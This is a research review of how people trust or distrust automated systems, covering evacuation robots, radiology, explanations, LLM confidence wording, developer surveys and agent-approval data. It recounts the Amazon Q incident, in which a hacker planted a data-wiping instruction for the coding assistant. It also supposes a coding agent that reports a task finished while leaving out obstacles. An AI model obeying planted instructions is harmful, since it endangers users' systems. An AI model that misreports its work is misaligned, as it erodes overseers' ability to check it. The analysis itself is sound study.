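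*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports a later virtual evacuation in which the robot either led participants to the exit or pointed them towards another robot further on. In some versions, a crowd ran the opposite way.

| Share who followed the robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot led the way, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
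| Robot led the way, earlier mistake | 60% | Under 12% |
| Robots pointed the way, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots pointed the way, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When the robot led the way and there was no crowd, an earlier mistake made people 15 percentage points less likely to follow the robot. When they could follow a crowd instead, the same mistake made them at least 33 points less likely to follow the robot. This difference could help explain the result in the real building, where each volunteer was alone with the robot when they encountered the smoke.

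Even so, the virtual and physical results are hard to reconcile. If the true share who follow after a mistake were 60 percent, the chance that 13 people out of 13 would do so is about one in 770. People at a keyboard risk nothing by ignoring a robot. People in the building faced an alarm, smoke and a large robot, but they also had a researcher nearby. Wagner says attempts to confirm simulated results in physical experiments have had mixed success.

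Danger itself might increase trust. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people under threat are more inclined to hand responsibility to someone or something else. The volunteers' low realism ratings count against this explanation, since people who don't believe a fire is real have little reason to panic. But they may have felt some alarm in the moment and played it down in the questionnaire.

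Wagner and other researchers have simulated the emergency in virtual reality to test these explanations. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a tour in which the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a fire or a shooting begins. The robot then leads people away from clearly marked exits.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues address the objection about obedience in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. Participants first practise leaving the robot and choosing their own exit, so they know the simulation allows it. In one group the robot shuts down when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. The 2016 experiment had no such group. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the simulated crisis seriously and behave much as people did in the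 earlier physical studies, but give no figures for how many follow the robot.

### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of judging the evidence oneself. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and graded how suspicious they looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

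| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the right grade in only 46 percent of the cases with a bad suggestion. There were only five of them, so that figure is rough. The radiologists also knew their grades would not affect any patient, and might have looked more carefully in a clinic.

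A 2025 trial in Pakistan found a smaller effect with a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors to diagnose. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate its answers critically. One group could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT. For the other group, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The first group scored 85 percent on average and the second 73 percent.

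The two studies differ too much to show that doctors have become more careful since 2023. The Pakistani scores average all six cases, and both groups got sound advice on three of them, so the loss on the three corrupted cases was probably about twice as large as the overall gap. Doctors who had learned to question AI still accepted a lot of bad advice from it.

Both experiments resemble a well-planned attack, in which the system usually works properly but gives wrong advice in selected cases. One important difference from the forecasting studies is that Dietvorst's participants saw the true result after every practice forecast, so they could not miss the model's errors. A radiologist often learns only months later, if at all, whether a suggestion was wrong.

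### What makes people drop a machine or follow it

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found the opposite of aversion in *Algorithm Appreciation*. In one experiment, people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received a piece of advice and then guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from other people, although the number was identical. The researchers measured its influence with a simple ratio:

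weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A ratio of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 160 pounds and received advice of 180 would move to 169 pounds for the algorithm and 166 for other people.

Logg's results conflict less with Dietvorst's than the papers' titles suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also had more confidence in the model than in the human until they saw it perform. People often seem to start with a favourable view of an algorithm and then react strongly to evidence that it is imperfect.

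Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on whose judgment it would replace. When Logg and her colleagues asked people whose estimate should determine their pay, 88 percent chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Self-confidence depends on how hard the task seems. In Dietvorst's Study 2, people who only had to come within 20 percentiles of the truth were more confident in their own forecasts, and fewer of them chose the model.

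The best evidence on how the type of task affects people's preference for AI is *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that statistically combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for it to treat each case individually. Otherwise, they tend to prefer a human. For example, people favour AI for detecting fraud but not for therapy or job interviews.

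Dietvorst's studies fit this pattern. Participants thought a human was better than the model at treating each student individually, but they did not think this in the task about states and airline passengers. Watching the model perform also put people off it more in the student studies. But the two tasks differed in other ways, including how much the model outperformed people, so the need for individual treatment may not be the reason.

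Qin and colleagues also found that people responded more favourably to physical robots than to algorithms without a body. This could be one reason people followed the guide robot and dropped the forecasting model. But guiding people through a building differs from forecasting in so many other ways that nobody can say how much the robot's body contributed.

Expertise makes people rely less on advice in general, which helps only if the advice is bad. In another of Logg's experiments, national security professionals gave less weight to algorithmic advice than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The very experienced radiologists benefited from relying less on the suggestions when those were wrong.

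Time pressure is the weakest of the usual explanations. The people who followed the robot faced an alarm, while the forecasters could think as long as they liked, but the two experiments were also very different in other ways. In the screen maze, where a clock was always running, adding a story about an emergency barely changed the share of people who lost trust.

| Condition | People are more likely to drop a machine when | People are more likely to follow a machine when |
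|---|---|---|
| Feedback | They see its errors clearly and repeatedly | They rarely learn whether it was right |
| Alternative | They can rely on themselves and feel able to | They have nobody else to follow, or doubt their own skill |
| Task | Each case seems to need individual treatment | The machine seems more capable and cases seem alike |
| Control | They must accept its output unchanged | They can adjust its output, even slightly |
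| Expertise | They have long experience of the task | They are new to the task |
| Time pressure | They can stop and compare | They must act at once (weak evidence) |

These are tendencies across groups, and they can have opposite effects. A senior radiologist has the skill to reject a bad suggestion but may never learn that it was bad. Someone using an unfamiliar navigation app can see at once that it has led them to a dead end but may have no other way to find the hotel.

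### How an attack could cause either mistake

Losing trust can do more harm than the attack that caused it. Suppose an airport planner uses a model like the one in the larger airline study, which was wrong by 4.3 ranks on average, while people were wrong by 8.3. An attacker doubles the model's error for one week, adding 4.3 ranks of error to each forecast, and the company then repairs it completely. If the planner goes back to manual forecasts for the next ten weeks, each of those forecasts has 4.0 ranks more error than the repaired model would have had. With the same number of forecasts every week, avoiding the model adds about nine times as much error in total as the attack did.

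The planner can't know in advance that the repair has worked, so a few weeks of caution are reasonable. Comparing both the model's forecasts and the planner's own with the actual results for a while would show whether the model had recovered. But Dietvorst's participants saw that kind of comparison, and most still chose the human. The planner would probably need to see a long record, and perhaps be free to make small adjustments, before relying on the model again.

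The robot experiment casts doubt on the hope Fan and colleagues raised that users who lose trust in a compromised system will protect themselves by no longer relying on it. People may see a machine fail and still do what it tells them, especially if it is giving clear directions and they have no other plan. Wagner's slides on online evacuations suggest that the latest message can affect people's trust more than their memory of an error. About 23 percent trusted the robot when it apologized or made a promise right after its mistake, compared with about 70 percent when it did so right before they chose an exit. An attacker who controls a system can also control what it tells people just before they decide.

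If the system might still be compromised, its operator would therefore do better to switch it off than to publish a warning and leave the decision to users. But switching it off can also harm people who have no good alternative, such as someone alone in a smoke-filled building. A sign or staff member pointing to another exit would give that person something else to follow, which made a large difference in the virtual evacuation.

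Neither remedy helps if nobody notices the attack. If an attacker corrupted one in every hundred suggestions to inexperienced radiologists, and they responded like those in Dratsch's experiment, their accuracy on the affected images would fall from about 80 to 20 percent. Their accuracy on all images would fall by only 0.6 percentage points, which a hospital could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

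## Whether explanations help people judge a model: the apartment-price experiment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) reported four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In three of the four, people who could see the model's formula were worse at correcting its largest mistakes. The experiments tested a common belief that users trust a system about the right amount once they can see how it works. If that is right, radiologists who could see how the software reached its suggestions might reject more of the wrong ones. EU lawmakers partly adopted the idea in the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions.

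### One model shown in four ways

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York, and participants saw eight facts about each one, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. The simpler version of the model used only two of them:

predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw this formula with each prediction, and others saw only the prediction. Two more groups had a version that used all eight facts, again with the formula either visible or hidden, and a fifth group had no model. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the first four groups came from how the model looked rather than what it predicted.

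In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who were given a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The table shows the averages for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve, from the paper's 2021 version.

| Group | People | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance from the model's prediction | Distance from the real price |
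|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula visible, two facts | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula visible, eight facts | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Formula hidden, two facts | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Formula hidden, eight facts | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula understood the model best, since they were much better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who had the eight-fact version with its formula hidden. They said they were slightly more confident in the predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but in the second experiment this difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

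Having any of the models reduced people's average error by more than a quarter. Copying the model's prediction every time would have reduced it further, to about $165,000, judging by the prices in the paper's appendix. So people relied on the model too little for ordinary apartments, and seeing the formula didn't fix that.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The short formula gives:

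3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The formula would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even when the extra ones leave hardly any living space. Anyone who could see the formula had enough information to notice this problem.

Participants saw the model predict a price of $1.5 million. People who saw the two-fact formula estimated $1.48 million on average, and people who saw the eight-fact formula estimated $1.38 million. With the formula hidden, the averages were $1.36 million for the two-fact version and $1.25 million for the eight-fact version. Overall, people who could see a formula gave estimates significantly closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not (p = 0.003).

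Nobody can say exactly how wrong these estimates were, because the apartment did not exist. The previous apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the short formula predicted $1,190,000. People with a model priced this apartment less accurately than people without one, and those who could see a formula were less accurate than those who could not. The evidence for this apartment is more mixed, though, because the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

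New York prices might have confused people who live elsewhere, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten. The result for the three-bathroom apartment was the same.

### Why the formula didn't help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Participants had guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own price. Those who saw the short formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million, so they started from a high number. Those who saw no formula often guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout.

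The other explanation was that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they paid less attention to the apartment. The last two experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before they knew they would get any help. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their prices. This time, people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes. Pricing the apartment first may have made them notice the bathrooms, and it also gave them their own number as an anchor.

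In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-fact model and did not have to guess its predictions. As before, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain the effect. Half the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's price, and those among them who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't.

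This fits the idea that the formula distracted people, but the researchers did not measure attention. The formula may also have made the price look justified, since someone who reads that a bathroom adds $350,000 may take it as a fact about Manhattan. A warning would help in either case. The warning may not have removed the harm completely. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the remaining difference had a p-value of 0.101, which is only weak evidence that the formula had no effect.

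The researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula, and designed the three-bathroom apartment to exploit it. Transparency can therefore help someone who has time to search a model for weaknesses, whether an auditor or an attacker. It helped much less when people were estimating a price and had no particular reason to look for a flaw.

The participants were also members of the public who received a flat fee regardless of their accuracy. Estate agents with money at stake might have noticed the bathrooms. The model was also very simple, but few systems in use today have a formula that fits on one line, and the eight-fact formula was already long enough that people who saw it were the worst at guessing the model's predictions.

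### Explanations that win agreement

Giving a reason for each answer is another way to make a model easier to judge. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a problem with earlier evidence that such explanations improve decisions. In the studies they reviewed, including the apartment experiment, the AI alone did better than people working with it. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would have improved their results, even if it didn't improve their judgement.

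They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88 percent, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. They generally made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, so the losses when it was wrong roughly cancelled the gains when it was right. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps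 because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

A calculation shows how such an explanation can seem to help. Suppose that in a task with two possible answers, people accept 80 percent of a model's right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, and that an explanation raises both figures by ten percentage points.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | People's accuracy without the explanation | People's accuracy with the explanation |
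|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 85% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 56% | 50% |

A company that tests the explanation on a good model will find that it helps. If an attacker later corrupts the model so that most of its answers are wrong, the same explanation will make users' decisions worse.

Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was below about 89 percent. People then agreed less with its uncertain answers, but they still had to work out the right answers themselves, and their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

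In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think for themselves. In one design, people made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. In others, they had to wait for the recommendation or click to ask for it. People followed wrong advice significantly less often with these designs than when they were only shown explanations. This agrees with the third apartment experiment, in which people who had set a price first were no longer misled by the formula.

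However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would probably drop the steps that protected its users best. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

### The same problem with language models

These results all date from 2021 or earlier and concern simple formulas and classifiers. Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reviews the newer studies and similarly reports that explanations can increase reliance, while expressions of uncertainty can reduce it. This fits the 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which people's trust hardly changed when persuasive explanations accompanied wrong answers.

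In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people slightly better overall at following right advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. The gain came from people following right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed people who had finished high school a model's answers to hard maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and few participants could have solved the problems themselves. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. One group saw the model's reasoning trace,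 the long text it generates before answering. The rates below are calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
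| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Only showing arguments on both sides clearly reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Palod and colleagues conclude that the other explanations persuade people without informing them. That fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of wrong answers as well as right ones. It seems too negative for the full trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2.

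Each group had only 25 people, and each person had eight problems, so all of these differences are uncertain. The gap in accuracy between 54 and 60 percent could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that no explanation helped much, since random guessing would have been right half the time.

### What a model's wording conveys

A language model assigns probabilities to its possible answers, and researchers can use these to measure its confidence, but users usually see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. They gave 301 people questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

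In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models assigned a higher probability to the right one about 75 to 78 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 59 to 60 percent of the time. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that people mostly didn't get from the explanations.

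People also thought the answers were more accurate than they were. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers included an unusually large share that the models answered with low confidence. The models were right only about 50 to 63 percent of the time, and someone used to a chatbot that does better would naturally guess too high. Current models make fewer errors, so the size of the gap may have changed.

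In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the explanations. People's confidence fell when an answer began with "I am not sure" and rose when it began with "I am sure". Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) also made people more confident than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This simulation reused answers people had already given, with cut-off points chosen to fit the data, so a product that matched its wording to its confidence might do less well.

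In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves. Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their estimates but not the accuracy of their answers. Most lacked the knowledge to correct an answer they doubted. When they overruled the model, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of the same questions. People like these benefit from knowing that an answer is doubtful because they can then look it up or ask someone.

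Honest wording also can't be more accurate than the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models typically separate right from wrong about 70 to 85 percent of the time when researchers compare pairs of answers in this way on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25 percent of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5 percent.

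### Signs that change when the answer is wrong

Information improves judgement when it tends to look different for right and wrong answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

new odds that the answer is right = old odds × (share of right answers with the sign / share of wrong answers with the sign)

Suppose a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If a fluent explanation comes with every answer, right or wrong, it gives users no information about which answers are right. The odds should stay at 4 to 1, even if reading the explanation makes users more confident. Now suppose the phrase "I am not sure" appears with 10 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. When the phrase appears, the odds fall to 4 × (0.10 / 0.50) = 0.8, or a 44 percent chance that the answer is right. When it is absent, the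 chance rises to 88 percent.

Length, fluency and one-sided arguments are poor signs by this test, because a model can produce them just as easily for a wrong answer. The apartment formula, by contrast, did contain evidence of the mistake, but people had to combine it with the floor plan to notice, and most didn't. The warning about the bathrooms pointed directly to the problem, but a company could only provide such a warning if it could detect unusual cases.

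Other signs that help people judge a model also make its answers easier to check. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while visible inconsistencies and links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that findings on explanations conflict, and cites a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations helped. People in that study solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard maze much easier to check.

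An attack can make some of these signs useless. Someone who controls a chatbot can make it write "I am sure" before every wrong answer. A user who had learned to trust that phrase would then be worse off than one who ignored it. The attacker would have a harder time faking a source that the user opens, a warning from separate software, or an estimate the user made before asking.

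## Coding assistants: rising use, low stated trust

In surveys, a growing share of programmers use coding assistants, but fewer than half say they trust the accuracy of the output. These results suggest that losing trust doesn't make people give up AI, since that effect should show up among programmers. Many of them use the assistants every day and have heard that attackers can tamper with them. They can also check an AI system's work better than most users can, because they can read, run and test the code.

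### What developers tell Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. Until 2025 the question on use was "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" The question on trust, which referred to people's development work, was "How much do you trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools". The figures below come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025).

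| Year | Use AI tools now | Use or plan to use | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | Who answered about trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 70% | 42% | 6% "highly" | Users and people planning to use AI |
| 2024 | 62% | 76% | 43% | 30% (8% "highly") | Roughly, current users only |
| 2025 | 79% | 84% | 33% | 46% (20% "highly") | Almost everyone, including non-users |

The last column of the table could explain much of the apparent fall in developers' trust in AI as their use of it rose. In 2025, 21.5 percent of respondents did not use AI tools, and nearly all of them seem to have answered the trust question. If all of them distrusted the tools, distrust among users would have been about 31 percent, almost the same as in 2024, and trust about 42 percent.

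That is an extreme assumption. If 70 percent of the non-users distrusted the tools and 10 percent trusted them, users would have split evenly, with 39 percent on each side. Distrust among users would then have risen by about nine points in a year instead of the fifteen in the table.

Favourable views of AI tools fell from 72 percent to 60 percent between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) suggests that the novelty wore off for students as they met inaccurate or confusing answers. But the group answering this question also changed, from people who used AI or planned to in 2024 to almost everyone in 2025. If all the favourable views in 2025 came from users and planners, 71 percent of that group held them, almost the same as in 2024.

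The low level of trust is more certain than the decline. Even on the most generous assumption, fewer than half of the people using these tools in 2025 trusted their accuracy. In a separate survey of 1,095 developers by the team behind Solidity, a programming language for blockchains, 88 percent used AI at least monthly, but 45 percent distrusted its output.

In its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow asked a different question, "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents", and offered new answer choices. The results cover 14,304 people.

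| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up four of these answers and reports that 87 percent had some trust in AI, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The comparison doesn't work, because a developer who somewhat distrusts AI code and therefore tests all of it would have counted as distrustful in 2025 and as trusting in 2026 without changing their mind. The new question is better for learning what people's trust depends on, and the most common answer by far was being able to check the AI's output.

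The respondents also volunteered for the survey, and according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see it, so the results may not represent developers in general.

### Where security ranks among their reasons

Developers mostly complain about the quality of the tools' output. In 2024, 66 percent said distrust of the output was a challenge for their company or team, and 63 percent said the tools lacked context about their code. In 2025, 66 percent were frustrated by answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45 percent said debugging AI-written code took more time. The list of frustrations had no option for security, so respondents had to write in any security concerns.

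Stack Overflow did mention security in its 2025 survey when it asked about AI agents, which carry out a series of steps, such as editing files and running commands, with little human involvement. Eighty-seven percent of respondents agreed that they were concerned about agents' accuracy, and 81 percent about the security and privacy of data. Nearly equal shares, 57 and 56 percent, agreed strongly. As in polls of the general public, hacking seems to rank high when a survey mentions it, though "security and privacy" also covers a company's code ending up on an AI firm's servers without any attack.

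Despite these worries, the share of developers using agents rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 59 percent in a smaller survey in April 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use rose from 14 to 37 percent over the same period.

### How often users let an agent act alone

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, can see what the tool's users approve. This gives it better evidence of how closely developers supervise an agent than surveys of use, which don't measure supervision. Anthropic found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. When the company first studied their supervision, the tool asked for permission before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

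A summary of that study on jc-aiwiki reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, while people with 750 or more did so over 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times.

Anthropic interprets its findings as a sign that users steadily build trust (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026). Someone who has watched an agent complete hundreds of tasks has learned which ones it does well. They can stop approving routine steps, watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. The extra interruptions fit this account, but part of the increase may occur because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step,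 so they have to interrupt it.

People becoming careless could also explain these figures. After a few hundred harmless requests, clicking "yes" becomes a habit, and people turn the requests off just to avoid clicking. Two other explanations involve no change in anyone's trust. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. And some users may always have wanted fewer interruptions but taken a while to change the default, as Anthropic acknowledges.

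Later data give some support to the idea that users are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed. But a safe plan may still not be what the user wanted, so the rejections show that people read plans, not that they check them for danger.

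The company then tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though people who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

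Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most requests, so it had a reason to show that human review works badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Even if developers protecting their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss about 59 percent of them.

Experienced users who turn approvals off may therefore give up less protection than it seems, because approvals were giving many of them little protection. Researchers could test whether these users have better reasons for their trust or have just stopped checking by showing harmless imitations of dangerous commands to new and experienced users in their own projects. They could also check whether people turn approvals off for throwaway experiments but leave them on for code that customers depend on.

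This will be harder to learn from ordinary usage data in future, because in August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A user who approves nothing may just not have changed the settings.

### Tampering with Amazon's assistant

In July 2025 a hacker tampered with the Amazon Q extension, which adds Amazon's coding assistant to a widely used code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the hacker submitted a change to the extension's public code on 13 July, obtained administrator access, and added an instruction telling the assistant to wipe data. Amazon included the instruction in the version it released on 17 July. The hacker used an ordinary intrusion to attack the language model, by planting text for it to follow.

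The instruction never ran, and AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, says a syntax error prevented any changes to customers' systems. The company replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and released a clean version. Johnivan (2025) writes in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* that the hacker aimed to warn users about the product's weaknesses.

Amazon was slower to tell people about it. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code Compromised* calls the company's first response "opaque" and says it first acknowledged the incident in a bulletin on 23 July, six days after the tampered release. By then the hacker had contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". Late disclosure was part of the bad response in the Vehicle X experiments, so Amazon had reason to expect some damage to trust.

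No public source seems to show that use of the extension fell. Neither Amazon's bulletin nor the news reports give usage figures for the following months. SC Media's count of more than 964,000 installations includes every installation since the extension first appeared, so it would not drop if developers removed the extension.

Developers' use of AI agents overall nearly doubled between the 2025 survey and April 2026, so the attack did not lead developers to abandon agents widely. Amazon may still have lost customers. A developer who stopped trusting Amazon Q could quickly switch to another company's assistant, and would then appear in the surveys as a satisfied user of AI. The case is also a weak test of whether attacks erode trust, because the attack failed to destroy anything and many users may never have heard of it.

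### Obstacles that a model leaves out

A coding agent could also mislead its user without being attacked. For example, it might report that a task is finished without mentioning that a missing file blocked part of the work.

Developers can't test everything, so many decide what to check partly from what the agent reports. Suppose an agent runs into an obstacle in 10 of every 100 tasks, and a developer examines only the tasks where it mentions one. If the agent mentions nine of the ten, the developer misses one doubtful result, but if a new version mentions only six, the developer misses four. The developer would also see fewer reports of trouble and could easily conclude that the agent had improved. Stated trust might then rise even though the new version reports obstacles less reliably.

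A developer who discovered the gap might doubt the agent's other reports, as California's regulators doubted Cruise's after the company left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The developer might then check for missing files and failed steps even when the agent reports that it has finished. In that case their stated trust would fall, but they might use the agent as much as before.

### Why developers use tools they distrust

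A tool that is often wrong can still save time. Let W be the time a job takes by hand, C the time it takes to check the assistant's version, and p the share of jobs the assistant gets right. If checking catches every mistake, and the developer redoes every failed job from scratch, then:

average time with the assistant = C + (1 − p)W

This is less than W whenever C is less than pW. If a job takes an hour by hand and the assistant gets 60 percent of jobs right, using it saves time as long as checking takes less than 36 minutes. If checking takes ten minutes, the average job takes 34 minutes. A developer could therefore truthfully tell Stack Overflow that they distrust the assistant's accuracy and still have good reason to use it all day.

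Developers' reports about agents fit this calculation. Among those who used agents in 2025, 69 percent agreed that agents had increased their productivity, but only about 37 percent agreed that agents had improved the quality of their code. These are users' own impressions, and people who found agents useless had presumably stopped using them. Still, the responses suggest that developers value agents for speed and don't need to believe that the code is especially good.

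The time saved also depends on how long checking takes. If checking took 40 minutes instead of ten, the average job in the example would take 64 minutes, longer than without the assistant. The 45 percent who said that AI-written code takes longer to debug may be losing time this way on some of their work. In *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, based on more than 1,100 responses, Sonar calls verification the new bottleneck. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial reason to stress this.

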